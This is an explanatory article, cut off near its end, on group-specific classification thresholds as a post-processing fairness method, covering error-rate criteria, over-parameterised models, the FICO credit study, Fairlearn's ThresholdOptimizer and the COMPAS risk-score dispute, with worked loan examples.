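# Group-specific classification thresholds as a fairness method, and how they work on over-parameterised models

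## Scores, thresholds, error rates and models that fit their training data perfectly

Group-specific classification thresholds are a method for making a classifier's decisions more equal across groups of people. A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes, for example by predicting whether a loan applicant will repay or default, or whether a chest X-ray shows disease. A computer usually derives the rule from past records. Most classifiers give each case a number, called a score, and then compare it with a cut-off, called a threshold. Usually the same threshold applies to everybody. The method instead sets a separate threshold for each sensitive group, meaning a set of people who share a protected trait such as sex or race, and leaves the model that produces the scores unchanged.

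Robert Thorndike proposed different cut-offs for different groups in educational testing in 1971, according to the *Classification* chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gave the version now in common use, with a procedure for computing the thresholds from the scores of any trained model. However, many of today's models are neural networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly, and it is not obvious that group-specific thresholds still work on them.

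### Scores and what a threshold does to them

S is the score, Y is the true outcome (1 if positive, 0 if negative), D is the decision and G is the group. A threshold t gives the positive decision, D = 1, to every case with S ≥ t. If the score is the probability of a positive outcome and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best threshold is 1/2, which produces the fewest mistakes. If one kind is worse, the best threshold changes. For example, a lender that loses 1.5 times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even on applicants with a 60% chance of repaying (0.6 × 1 = 0.4 × 1.5), so it sets its threshold at 0.6.

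Take an invented lender with that threshold and two groups of 1,000 applicants each. The model gives every applicant one of five scores.

| Score | Applicants in A | Of whom would repay | Applicants in B | Of whom would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 300 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 150 | 45 | 250 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 250 | 175 | 150 | 105 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 270 | 100 | 90 |
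| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 400 |

The base rate is the share of a group that is truly positive, P(Y = 1 | G = g). Here it is 60% in A and 40% in B. The scores are also calibrated, meaning that among cases with score s, a fraction s is truly positive, or P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s. In the table this holds within each group, a stronger condition called calibration within groups, P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s. For example, 70% of the applicants with a score of 0.7 would repay, whether they belong to A or B. Calibration describes everyone who shares a score, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that any particular applicant has a 70% probability of repaying.

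Calibrated scores are a realistic starting point. According to *Classification*, ordinary training with no fairness measure often produces approximate calibration within groups, provided that group membership can be inferred from the data. It usually can be, even without a column for sex or race, because many other features correlate slightly with the trait and together reveal it. For the same reason, deleting the column does little to make a model fair.

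Three rates describe the decisions that follow from a threshold:

- The true positive rate, TPR = P(D = 1 | Y = 1), is the share of truly positive cases that get the positive decision. One minus the TPR is the false negative rate (FNR).
- The false positive rate, FPR = P(D = 1 | Y = 0), is the share of truly negative cases that get the positive decision.
- The positive predictive value, PPV = P(Y = 1 | D = 1), is the share of positive decisions that turn out to be correct.

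With the cut-off at 0.6, the lender approves the applicants who scored 0.7 or 0.9.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 250 + 300 = 550 | 150 + 100 = 250 |
| Approved, would repay | 175 + 270 = 445 | 105 + 90 = 195 |
| Approved, would default | 550 − 445 = 105 | 250 − 195 = 55 |
| TPR | 445 / 600 = 74.2% | 195 / 400 = 48.8% |
| FPR | 105 / 400 = 26.3% | 55 / 600 = 9.2% |
| PPV | 445 / 550 = 80.9% | 195 / 250 = 78.0% |

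The lender turns away about a quarter of the people in A who would have repaid, and just over half of those in B. Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, because the lender decides correctly on 740 applicants in each group. The 260 mistakes in A consist of 155 wrongful refusals and 105 bad loans, while the 260 in B consist of 205 wrongful refusals and 55 bad loans.

The scores themselves are sound. Calibration determines what a score means but not how many people receive it, and more of B's good payers score 0.5 or below. The small difference in PPV also comes from how the scores are distributed. With calibrated scores, PPV is the average score among approved applicants, and A's approved applicants are more concentrated at 0.9. A score that is perfectly calibrated in both groups can therefore lose that property once a threshold reduces it to yes or no.

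The term "positive" regularly causes confusion. In lending, the positive outcome is the one the applicant wants, so a false positive is a person who gets a loan and defaults. In criminal justice and medicine, the positive class is often the bad outcome, such as reoffending or disease, so a false positive may be a person held in jail without need.

### What equal treatment could mean

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal rates of positive decisions:

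P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The lender approves 55% of applicants in A and 25% in B, which is far from equal approval rates. Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to requiring equal rates. The requirement allows a lender to choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. It also rules out perfect decisions whenever base rates differ, since a lender that correctly predicted who would repay would approve 60% of A and 40% of B.

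Their alternatives compare people who have the same true outcome. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Equalized odds adds the same demand for false positive rates:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

The lender violates equal opportunity because its TPRs for groups A and B differ by 25.4 percentage points. It also violates equalized odds, which requires equal FPRs as well. The FPRs differ by 17.1 points, and people in A who will default are almost three times as likely to get a loan as those in B. A perfect predictor would satisfy both criteria, with a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0% in each group.

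The criteria also react differently when a population changes. The approval rate in a group with base rate p is TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), which for B gives 0.488 × 0.4 + 0.092 × 0.6 = 0.25. If B's base rate rose to 60% while its TPR and FPR stayed the same, approvals in B would rise to 32.9% and PPV to 88.9%, even though the lender would treat good and bad payers as before. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) concludes more generally that a shift of this kind preserves equalized odds but can change demographic parity.

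Critics of equal error rates point out that if base rates differ, even the best possible predictor will generally have unequal error rates, so forcing them to match makes decisions worse in at least one group than they could have been. Equal error rates also conflict with calibration in such cases, a problem that became prominent through criminal risk scores. Defenders usually reply that high error rates may fall on groups already at a disadvantage, and that having to report and equalise them gives the decision maker a reason to collect better data. A harder objection is that if the recorded outcome Y reflects past injustice, equal error rates with respect to it show little about fairness, though this counts equally against any classifier trained on Y.

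### Before, during or after training

Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by removing the correlation between the sensitive trait and the other features. In-processing adds a fairness penalty or constraint during training. Post-processing changes the outputs or decisions of a finished model, as group-specific thresholds do. The open-source toolkit Fairlearn has a tool of each kind, and its ThresholdOptimizer implements the method of Hardt and colleagues.

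Researchers have studied post-processing less than in-processing or pre-processing. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) covers 341 publications, of which 212 used in-processing, 123 pre-processing and 56 post-processing, with some using more than one. Post-processing is appealing in practice because it requires little information. Setting the thresholds requires a sample of scores, groups and true outcomes, and applying them requires only a person's score and group, so the method works without access to the model's inner workings or training data. The drawback is that each decision openly uses group membership, which people object to and the law may not allow.

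### Over-parameterised models

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, such as the connection weights in a neural network. Training error is the share of training records that the model gets wrong. Test error is the same share on held-out data, which are labelled records not used in training. According to textbook statistics, test error follows a U-shaped curve as models grow. A model with too few parameters misses real patterns, and one with too many starts to fit random quirks of its training data, so on this view a training error of zero suggests a high test error.

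An over-parameterised model has enough capacity to reach zero training error. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in an image dataset with random ones, and standard networks still fitted the training set without error. The networks' test error was no better than chance. With the correct labels, the same kinds of network also fit the training set perfectly, but they do well on new images.

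The interpolation threshold is the model size at which training error first reaches zero. It is unrelated to classification thresholds. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) measured test error past this point. In one experiment, they trained models with increasing numbers of random features on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Test error followed the familiar U-shaped curve, rising sharply to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model could just fit every image and had no predictive ability. With more features, test error fell again, below the lowest point of the U. They named this pattern double descent.

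Their explanation is that a model at the interpolation threshold, where it is just large enough to fit every training point, can do so only with an irregular function. A larger model can fit the same points in many ways, and training tends to produce a smooth fit.

The number of parameters a model needs to fit its training data perfectly depends on the data. For a neural network, Belkin and colleagues put it at roughly the number of training examples times the number of classes. With 4,000 digit images and ten classes, that came to 40,000 parameters, or about 50 units in a single hidden layer. ImageNet has about a million photographs in a thousand classes, so a network would need around a billion parameters to fit it. Many networks built for ImageNet had fewer, so a large network is not necessarily over-parameterised.

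Test error depends on training as well as model size. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) defined the effective complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches close to zero training error. They found that test error peaks where this number roughly equals the size of the training set. Longer training raises the number, so a large network's test error can fall, rise and fall again as it trains. Adding data shifts the peak towards larger models. Wrong labels in the training set make the peak much sharper. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the team saw only a plateau with clean labels but a clear peak after they corrupted some.

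Researchers still disagree about what causes the peak and how much it matters. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trained image networks of increasing width with 20% of the labels randomised. Single networks showed the peak, but averaging the predictions of many sampled networks left no pronounced peak. This suggests that much of the extra error comes from relying on one fitted model when the data cannot determine it. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that the peak generally does not appear in studies of how language and vision models scale, probably because ordinary training includes regularisation, which means measures such as early stopping that limit how closely a model fits its training data.

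For fairness, the region beyond the threshold, where training error is zero but test error is not, matters more than the peak. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why training and test error must differ there. If even the best possible classifier errs on a share q of new cases, a model with zero training error still errs on at least q of them, however much data it was trained on. Suppose the five scores in the loan example are the best that the available information allows. The best classifier then errs on 26% of applicants in each group. A network that fits the 2,000 records perfectly makes no errors on them but errs on at least 26% of the next 2,000 people.

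The same thing happens to differences between groups. Total training error is an average of the groups' error rates, weighted by their size:

error = (share of A) × (error in A) + (share of B) × (error in B)

A model that fits its training data perfectly approves every applicant who repaid and rejects every applicant who defaulted. On that data, both groups have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0%, so the model meets equal opportunity and equalized odds exactly. The same would be true however the applicants were grouped, even by the first letter of their surname, so it is not evidence that the model treats the groups equally.

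Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) call this an "illusion of fairness" in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*. They trained networks of different widths to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and found the interpolation threshold at a width of 11 channels. On the training photographs, the gap in false negative rate (FNR) between men and women fell to zero in an over-parameterised network but stayed above zero in an under-parameterised one.

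Demographic parity is the exception, as they note, because it does not depend on errors. A network that fits the loan records perfectly approves exactly the people who repaid, 60% of A and 40% of B, so the 20-point gap in approval rates remains visible on the training data. The gaps in TPR and FPR can return on new applicants, where the network makes errors and nothing makes them fall evenly across the groups.

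## Credit scores and how a threshold is chosen for each group

Hardt and colleagues start from a trained model. They take its scores for a sample of people, along with each person's group and true outcome, and look for the decision rule that loses least while meeting a chosen fairness criterion. To compare rules, they assign a loss to each kind of mistake. Suppose the lender in the loan example gains 4 on a repaid loan and loses 6 on a default. Lending to an applicant with score s then earns 4s − 6(1 − s) = 10s − 6 on average, which is 3 at a score of 0.9, 1 at 0.7 and −1 at 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.6 for everybody, the lender earns 445 × 4 − 105 × 6 = 1,150 from group A and 195 × 4 − 55 × 6 = 450 from group B. The total is 1,600, and no other rule that uses these scores earns more.

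### Lowering one cut-off or raising the other

At a cut-off of 0.6, the TPR is 74.2% in A and 48.8% in B. The lender can close most of this gap by lowering B's cut-off to 0.4, which admits the 200 applicants in B who scored 0.5, half of whom repay. B's TPR rises to 73.8% and its FPR to 25.8%, each within half a percentage point of A's rate. Profit falls from 1,600 to 1,400, and a smaller share of B's approved applicants repay.

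The lender could instead raise A's cut-off to 0.8. It would then refuse the 250 applicants in A who scored 0.7, of whom 175 would have repaid. A's TPR would drop to 45.0% and its FPR to 7.5%, close to B's 48.8% and 9.2%, and profit would fall to 1,350.

The two changes cost the lender similar amounts but affect applicants very differently. Lowering B's cut-off takes a loan from nobody, and the lender pays for the change, although 100 more people in B default, which may hurt them too. Raising A's cut-off denies loans to 175 people who would have repaid and gives nothing to anyone in B. The equal opportunity formula does not distinguish between the two changes, but lowering B's cut-off costs the lender slightly less in this example.

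### Finding the thresholds on the ROC curves

To search all possible cut-offs at once, Hardt and colleagues draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve for each group. Each threshold gives one point, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. A very high threshold approves nobody and gives the point (0%, 0%), and a very low one approves everybody and gives (100%, 100%). The points in between for the loan example are:

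| Cut-off | FPR in A | TPR in A | FPR in B | TPR in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.5% | 45.0% | 1.7% | 22.5% |
| 0.6 | 26.3% | 74.2% | 9.2% | 48.8% |
| 0.4 | 51.3% | 90.8% | 25.8% | 73.8% |
| 0.2 | 77.5% | 98.3% | 55.0% | 92.5% |

For equal opportunity, the lender needs points at the same height on both curves. It picks a target TPR, finds the cut-off that produces it in each group, adds up the profit and repeats this for other targets. The search is quick because the loss is a convex function of the target, so it falls to a single lowest value and then rises. Ternary search can therefore compare two targets, discard the range beyond the worse one and continue with the rest.

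If scores vary continuously, one fixed cut-off per group can achieve any TPR. The loan example has only five scores, so the TPR jumps from one row of the table to the next, and the lender has to randomise to reach a TPR between two rows. The best target is 73.8%, which B reaches with a cut-off of 0.4. To match it in A, the lender approves everyone who scored 0.9 and a random 98.6% of those who scored 0.7. The profit is 1,396.

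Equalized odds is harder because both rates have to match, so the two groups must share a single point. Their curves may meet only at the ends, where the lender approves nobody or everybody. Hardt and colleagues solve this by randomising thresholds. If a lender uses one cut-off with probability p and another with probability 1 − p, its expected TPR and FPR are weighted averages of the rates at the two cut-offs, so it can reach any point on the straight line between them. It can also reach the diagonal from (0%, 0%) to (100%, 100%) by ignoring the scores and approving a fixed share of applicants at random. By mixing a threshold with random approval, it can reach any point between a group's curve and the diagonal.

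Both groups can reach any point where their two areas overlap. The best point lies on the overlap's upper-left edge, which follows whichever curve is lower. In the loan example, the most profitable common point is where the curves cross, at an FPR of 26.1% and a TPR of 73.9%. To reach it, the lender approves all of A's applicants who score 0.9 and 99.1% of those who score 0.7. In B, it approves everyone who scores 0.5 or more and 0.9% of those who score 0.3. Profit is 1,391, only 5 less than under equal opportunity, because the two curves nearly coincide.

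Under equalized odds, the lender loses much more when one group's curve lies well below the other's. The common point then lies on the lower curve, so the lender has to make worse decisions about the better-predicted group until the two groups' rates match. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the lender can recover the loss only by improving its predictions for the worse-predicted group. Others object that the method harms one group without helping the other, and that deciding people's cases at random is hard to defend.

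A small tolerance can remove the need for randomisation. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, let the groups' rates differ by up to r, so the groups' points need only lie close together. They find the best pair of points by linear programming, a standard method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. In an example where exact equality required randomisation, a tolerance of 5 percentage points let every group use a fixed threshold. In the loan example, a tolerance of half a percentage point is enough for the fixed cut-offs of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B to satisfy equalized odds.

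| Rule in the loan example | Profit | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off at 0.6 | 1,600 | 100% |
| A at 0.6, B at 0.4 | 1,400 | 87.5% |
| Equal opportunity, exact | 1,396 | 87.3% |
| Equalized odds, exact | 1,391 | 87.0% |
| A at 0.8, B at 0.6 | 1,350 | 84.4% |
| Demographic parity, exact | 1,300 | 81.3% |

### When the model gives only yes or no

Some systems return a decision and keep the score hidden. The method still works, but it has less to work with. For each group, the new rule needs two probabilities: p, the chance of approving a person whom the model accepted, and q, the chance of approving a person whom the model rejected. The new rates are

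new TPR = p × TPR + q × (1 − TPR)

new FPR = p × FPR + q × (1 − FPR)

Two groups give four unknowns, each between 0 and 1. Equalized odds requires the new TPRs to match and the new FPRs to match. The lender's profit is

4 × (600 × new TPR in A + 400 × new TPR in B) − 6 × (400 × new FPR in A + 600 × new FPR in B)

The constraints and the profit are linear in the four unknowns, so the problem is a linear programme, which a computer can solve quickly. Equal opportunity uses the same programme without the constraint on the FPRs.

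If the lender has only the yes/no decisions made at a threshold of 0.6, the best solution keeps a random 73.4% of A's approvals and rejects everyone else in A. In B, it keeps every approval and also approves a random 11.1% of the people the model rejected. Both groups then have a TPR of 54.5% and an FPR of 19.3%, and profit is 1,022, compared with 1,391 when the lender has the scores. Without scores, the lender can't tell people in A who scored 0.9 from those who scored 0.7 when it withdraws approvals, and some of the extra loans in B go to people who scored 0.1.

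### The FICO study

FICO scores are a widely used American measure of creditworthiness. Hardt and colleagues used a sample of 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003, which the Federal Reserve had published in a report to Congress. The scores range from 300 to 850. The sensitive trait was race, with four groups: Asian, white non-Hispanic, Hispanic and black. Hardt and colleagues counted people as in default if they left a debt on any account unpaid for at least 90 days in the next 18 to 24 months. The inputs were the distribution of scores in each group, the default rate at each score and the size of each group.

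Lenders commonly used a cut-off of 620 for their best interest rates. At that score, 18% of people defaulted on at least one account, so Hardt and colleagues assumed a lender that breaks even when 82% of applicants do not default. A bad loan then costs the lender 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as turning down a good one. They computed the most profitable thresholds under five rules.

| Rule | How it sets thresholds | Share of maximum profit |
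|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | The break-even score in each group separately | 100% |
| Race blind | One break-even score for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Equal share of non-defaulters approved | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Equal shares of non-defaulters and of defaulters approved | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Equal share of all applicants approved | 69.8% |

Under the race-blind rule, black applicants who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Under demographic parity, they were more likely to qualify. Profit was 7.2% below the maximum under equal opportunity and 30.2% below it under demographic parity.

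On the FICO data, equalized odds cost 19.8% of the maximum profit, nearly three times as much as equal opportunity, whereas the two criteria cost almost the same in the loan example. The gap was larger on the FICO data because the groups' ROC curves differed. The scores predicted default most accurately for the white group, and equalized odds held every group to the accuracy of the worst-predicted one. The resulting rule was also more cautious, which made it slightly harder for non-defaulters in every group to get a loan.

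These percentages illustrate the method better than they predict what a real lender would lose. Hardt and colleagues calculated profit from population statistics, not from any lender's results. They also used default on any account as the outcome because its higher rate shows the difference between the criteria more clearly. The corresponding default rate on individual new loans was only about 2%. They treated the score distributions as known exactly, which is reasonable with 300,000 people but not with a few hundred.

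### When group thresholds are the best possible rule

A threshold rule uses only a person's score and group. Hardt and colleagues proved that no rule with access to all the available features can meet the same criterion with fewer mistakes if the score is Bayes optimal, meaning that it equals the true probability of a positive outcome given those features and the group.

The proof converts any rule that meets the criterion, however complicated, into one that needs only the score and the group. For each applicant, the new rule picks a random person with the same score and group, and gives the applicant the decision that the old rule would give that person. If the score is the true probability, then among people who share a score and a group, the other features add no information about who is truly positive. The swap therefore leaves the overall pattern of decisions, outcomes and groups unchanged,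 so every error rate and the total loss stay the same.

No real score is exactly Bayes optimal, so they also bounded the extra loss from using an imperfect one. The bound depends on d, the largest difference between the share of people above a threshold under the real score and under the Bayes-optimal score, across all thresholds, groups and true outcomes. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the best equalized-odds rule based on the real score has an expected loss at most 2√2 × d higher than the best possible equalized-odds rule. If d is 0.01, the extra loss is below 0.03.

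In *The cost of fairness in classification* (published in 2018 as *The cost of fairness in binary classification*), Menon and Williamson (2017) derived the best rule when the fairness criterion need hold only approximately. They gave unfairness a weight, λ, and minimised the loss from mistakes plus the weighted unfairness. For demographic parity, with the group as an input, the best rule adds a constant to the usual threshold in one group and subtracts a constant in the other. For equal opportunity, it multiplies the threshold by a different factor in each group.

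The loan example shows why the correction for demographic parity is additive and the one for equal opportunity is multiplicative. Demographic parity works like a fee of 1 on every approval in A and a subsidy of 1 on every approval in B. An applicant with score s is then worth 10s − 7 in A and 10s − 5 in B, so the thresholds are 0.7 and 0.5. For equal opportunity, the fee and subsidy apply only to approved people who repay, so the expected amount grows with the score. The fee in A is 1.43 per repaid loan, which makes an applicant worth 10s − 6 − 1.43s and gives a threshold of 0.7 again. The subsidy in B is 2.14 per repaid loan, which gives a threshold of 0.49. It is larger than the fee in A because B has fewer people who would repay, so approving each of them raises its TPR more. In A, both thresholds fall exactly on a score that 250 people share, so the exact solution has to approve only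 some of them.

Menon and Williamson found that if the classifier isn't given a person's group, the threshold varies from person to person. It rises with the probability, estimated from the other features, that the person belongs to the favoured group. They proposed training one model to predict the outcome and another to predict the group, then combining them. Changing λ afterwards only moves the thresholds, so neither model needs retraining.

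The thresholds also depend on the size of each group. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) gives the thresholds for demographic parity when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. As probabilities, these are 1/2 + t/(2 × share of A) for the favoured group A and 1/2 − t/(2 × share of B) for B, where a computer finds t by trying values until the gap in approval rates is small enough. If A makes up 90% of the population, B's threshold moves nine times as far as A's. With t = 0.09, the thresholds are 0.55 for A and 0.05 for B. Moving a small group's threshold changes few decisions overall, so it lowers overall accuracy only slightly, but it causes many mistakes for a group of that size.

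Later work has extended these results in several directions:

- **Equal opportunity with fewer outcomes.** Chzhen, Hebiri and colleagues derived the group thresholds for equal opportunity and estimated them from records without outcomes, once a labelled set had produced the scores. This works because accurate probabilities can stand in for outcomes. In the loan example, the scores of B's applicants add up to 400, the number who would repay.
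- **Randomisation.** Alabdulmohsin (2020), in *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization*, showed that group thresholds stay optimal in a broader setting, if the rule may randomise at the threshold itself.
- **More classes and unknown groups.** Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, cover demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, with two or more classes and with or without the group at decision time. For each possible decision about a person, they add to the expected loss a "fairness risk", a weighted sum of the probabilities that the person belongs to each group, and choose the decision with the lowest total.
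- **Several sensitive traits.** *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) finds that the best rule still consists of corrections to the ordinary threshold. It also shows that training with a suitable cost for each person's mistakes can produce the same rule as post-processing.

*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models* (Alabdulmohsin and Lucic, 2021) gives an example of why equalising approval rates can require randomisation. A sixth of the population is certain to be positive, a third has a 50% chance of being positive, and the remaining half is certain to be negative. Group A contains everyone who is certain to be positive and half of those certain to be negative, and group B contains everyone else. Approving only the people who are certain to be positive gives group A an approval rate of 40%. To match that rate in group B,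 the decision maker has to approve 70% of the people with a 50% chance, and must choose them at random because they all have the same score.

Some researchers prefer to avoid randomised decisions and accept a small remaining gap between groups. Jang, Shi and Wang (2021), in *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification*, fit a smooth curve to the scores for each combination of group and true outcome. They estimate error rates from these curves and adjust one fixed threshold per group to minimise the squared error rate plus a penalty on the squared gaps between groups. The penalty can combine several fairness criteria.

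### An objection, and how far the reply goes

All these guarantees depend on a good score. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, showed that post-processing can fail badly without one. In a version of their example, half of all people are truly positive. Group 1 contains 90% of the positives, and group 0 contains 90% of the negatives. The only other feature is a test that is right 80% of the time in each group.

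A classifier trained to make as few mistakes as possible ignores the test, because group membership predicts the outcome correctly 69% of the time when the two conflict. It accepts everyone in group 1 and rejects everyone in group 0, which gives an error rate of 10% and a TPR of 100% in group 1 and 0% in group 0. Post-processing then cannot distinguish between people in the same group, because they all have the same prediction. The only post-processing rules that satisfy equalized odds accept people without regard to their true outcome, and they err on half of all cases. Following the test alone would have satisfied equalized odds exactly and erred on only 20%.

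Woodworth and colleagues concluded that fairness has to be enforced during training. They proposed using half of the data to train a classifier under approximate fairness constraints and the other half to correct the remaining unfairness. They also proved that the training step is computationally intractable in general, and proposed a weaker criterion that makes it feasible for linear models.

Alabdulmohsin and Lucic reply that the result assumes access only to yes/no predictions, whereas their method uses scores. They are right about this example. In group 1, the true probability of being positive is 97% for people who pass the test and 69% for those who fail it. In group 0, the corresponding probabilities are 31% and 3%. A threshold of 0.8 in group 1 and 0.2 in group 0 approves exactly the people who pass. Post-processing the score therefore produces the same rule as following the test,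 with 20% errors and equal error rates across the groups.

The reply doesn't cover everything in the paper. In a second example, the model produces a score but is limited to one feature. It uses the group, which is more informative than the test result, and gives everybody in group 1 a score of 0.9 and everybody in group 0 a score of 0.1. These scores are perfectly calibrated within each group, but they no longer contain the test result, and no choice of thresholds can recover it. Information can also be lost without any limit on the features. A model trained with the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, ideally outputs only one of two values, so it fails on the first example just as the yes/no classifier did.

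The dispute is therefore about whether a score still separates the positive and negative members of each group, which calibration within groups does not guarantee. Xian and Zhao cite a sufficient condition from Globus-Harris and colleagues (2023) for post-processing to match in-processing. The condition is that the score is multicalibrated, which roughly means that it stays accurate within every subset of people that the competing models could pick out. In the second example, 97% of the people in group 1 who pass the test are positive, but their score is 0.9, so the score fails this condition.

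Cruz and Hardt found no sign of suboptimal scores in the census and survey tables they studied, but did not test images or text. They suggest that common methods for tabular data already produce nearly optimal scores. Sakata and Fukuchi still regard suboptimal scores as a practical problem. Before applying thresholds, they train the model so that its internal features lie closer to the decision boundary of the fairest classifier. This consistently gave them better accuracy than ordinary post-processing at the same level of fairness.

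### What ThresholdOptimizer computes

Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer lets a user apply the method in a few lines of code. The user supplies a model, a fairness criterion and an objective to maximise. The criterion can be demographic parity, equality of any one of the four error rates, or equalized odds. The objective is usually accuracy or balanced accuracy, which is the average of the TPR and the true negative rate. There is no option to enter custom gains and losses, so the lender in the loan example could not use the tool to maximise profit directly.

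For each group, the program lists every threshold that would change a decision and computes the resulting rates. It then divides the criterion's range, from 0 to 1, into a grid of 1,000 values by default. At each value, it finds the best objective each group can reach, mixing two thresholds where necessary, and averages the results, weighted by group size. It keeps the value with the highest average.

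Fairlearn's user guide applies group-specific thresholds to a logistic regression that predicts readmission from the hospital records of patients with diabetes. The thresholds are chosen so that women and men have equal true positive rates. For women, the classifier predicts readmission if the score is above 0.110, and with probability 0.371 if the score is between 0.096 and 0.110. For men, the threshold is effectively 0.104, with a 0.2% chance of a positive prediction just below it. The thresholds are low because the objective is balanced accuracy, which gives the rarer outcome extra weight.

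For equalized odds, the program picks the best point on the lowest of the groups' ROC curves. For groups with higher curves, it then ignores a share of the scores and flips a weighted coin instead. In the guide's example with race as the sensitive trait, it ignores the scores of 44.5% of Asian patients, whose curve is the highest, and 7.1% of white patients. It predicts readmission for a random 51.1% of the Asian patients whose scores it ignores. An Asian patient with a very low score therefore has a 22.7% chance (0.445 × 0.511) of a positive prediction, and one with a high score has only a 78.2% chance. The guide warns that this is levelling down, since it worsens predictions for the better-served group without improving them for anyone else.

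By default, Fairlearn trains the model itself and then computes the thresholds from the same records. An over-parameterised model can fit those records perfectly. The groups' error rates on them then already match, so the program finds no gap to correct, even if the error rates differ on new cases. A user can avoid this by training the model first, setting the prefit option and fitting the thresholds on held-out data.

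## Criminal risk scores and the cost in accuracy and calibration

In the credit example, equal error rates cost the lender money. When courts use risk scores, the losses are unnecessary jail time and crimes committed by people whom a judge released. The best-known case concerns COMPAS, which scores defendants from 1 to 10, with higher scores for those predicted to be more likely to reoffend. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whether to hold defendants before trial. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made it, replied that it predicted equally well for black and white defendants, and both sides had accurate figures to support their claims.

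### What each side measured

For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of people assessed in 2013 and 2014, then searched criminal records for new arrests. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. It treated a score of 5 or more as "higher risk" because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. Reoffending is the positive outcome, so a false positive is a person rated higher risk who had no new arrest within two years.

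| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| Higher-risk rating | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| FPR | 805 / 1,795 = 44.8% | 349 / 1,488 = 23.5% |
| FNR | 532 / 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 / 966 = 47.7% |
| PPV | 1,369 / 2,174 = 63.0% | 505 / 854 = 59.1% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk rating, while white defendants who reoffended were far more likely than black ones to have a low-risk rating. Northpointe emphasised PPV. About six in ten defendants with a higher-risk rating reoffended, whether they were black or white. The scores were also close to calibrated. Among defendants who scored 7, 60% of white and 61% of black defendants reoffended, according to *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*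 (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017).

The company, now called equivant, argues in its *Response to ProPublica* that the journalists wrongly found racial bias because of statistical and technical errors. It objected, among other things, that counting medium scores as higher risk inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that a stricter cut-off makes the disparity starker. If only scores of 8 or more count as higher risk, the false positive rate is 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

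### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected. Take a group of n people with base rate p. It contains np people who will reoffend, and the rating catches a share 1 − FNR of them, which makes np × (1 − FNR) true positives. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives for every true positive. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the n(1 − p) people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

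FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their FPRs and FNRs cannot both match unless every positive decision is correct.

For black defendants in Broward, the three factors are 1.06, 0.59 and 0.72, which multiply to an FPR of 44.8%. For white defendants, they are 0.65, 0.69 and 0.52, which multiply to 23.5%. The difference in base rates alone would make the black FPR 1.63 times the white one. The lower FNR among black defendants raises this ratio and their slightly higher PPV lowers it, giving a ratio of 1.91.

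The loan example shows the same conflict from the other direction. With cut-offs of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, the error rates almost match, but 80.9% of approved applicants in A repay and only 65.6% in B. The identity reproduces the FPRs:

- Group A: 1.5 × 0.236 × 0.742 = 26.3%
- Group B: 0.667 × 0.525 × 0.738 = 25.8%

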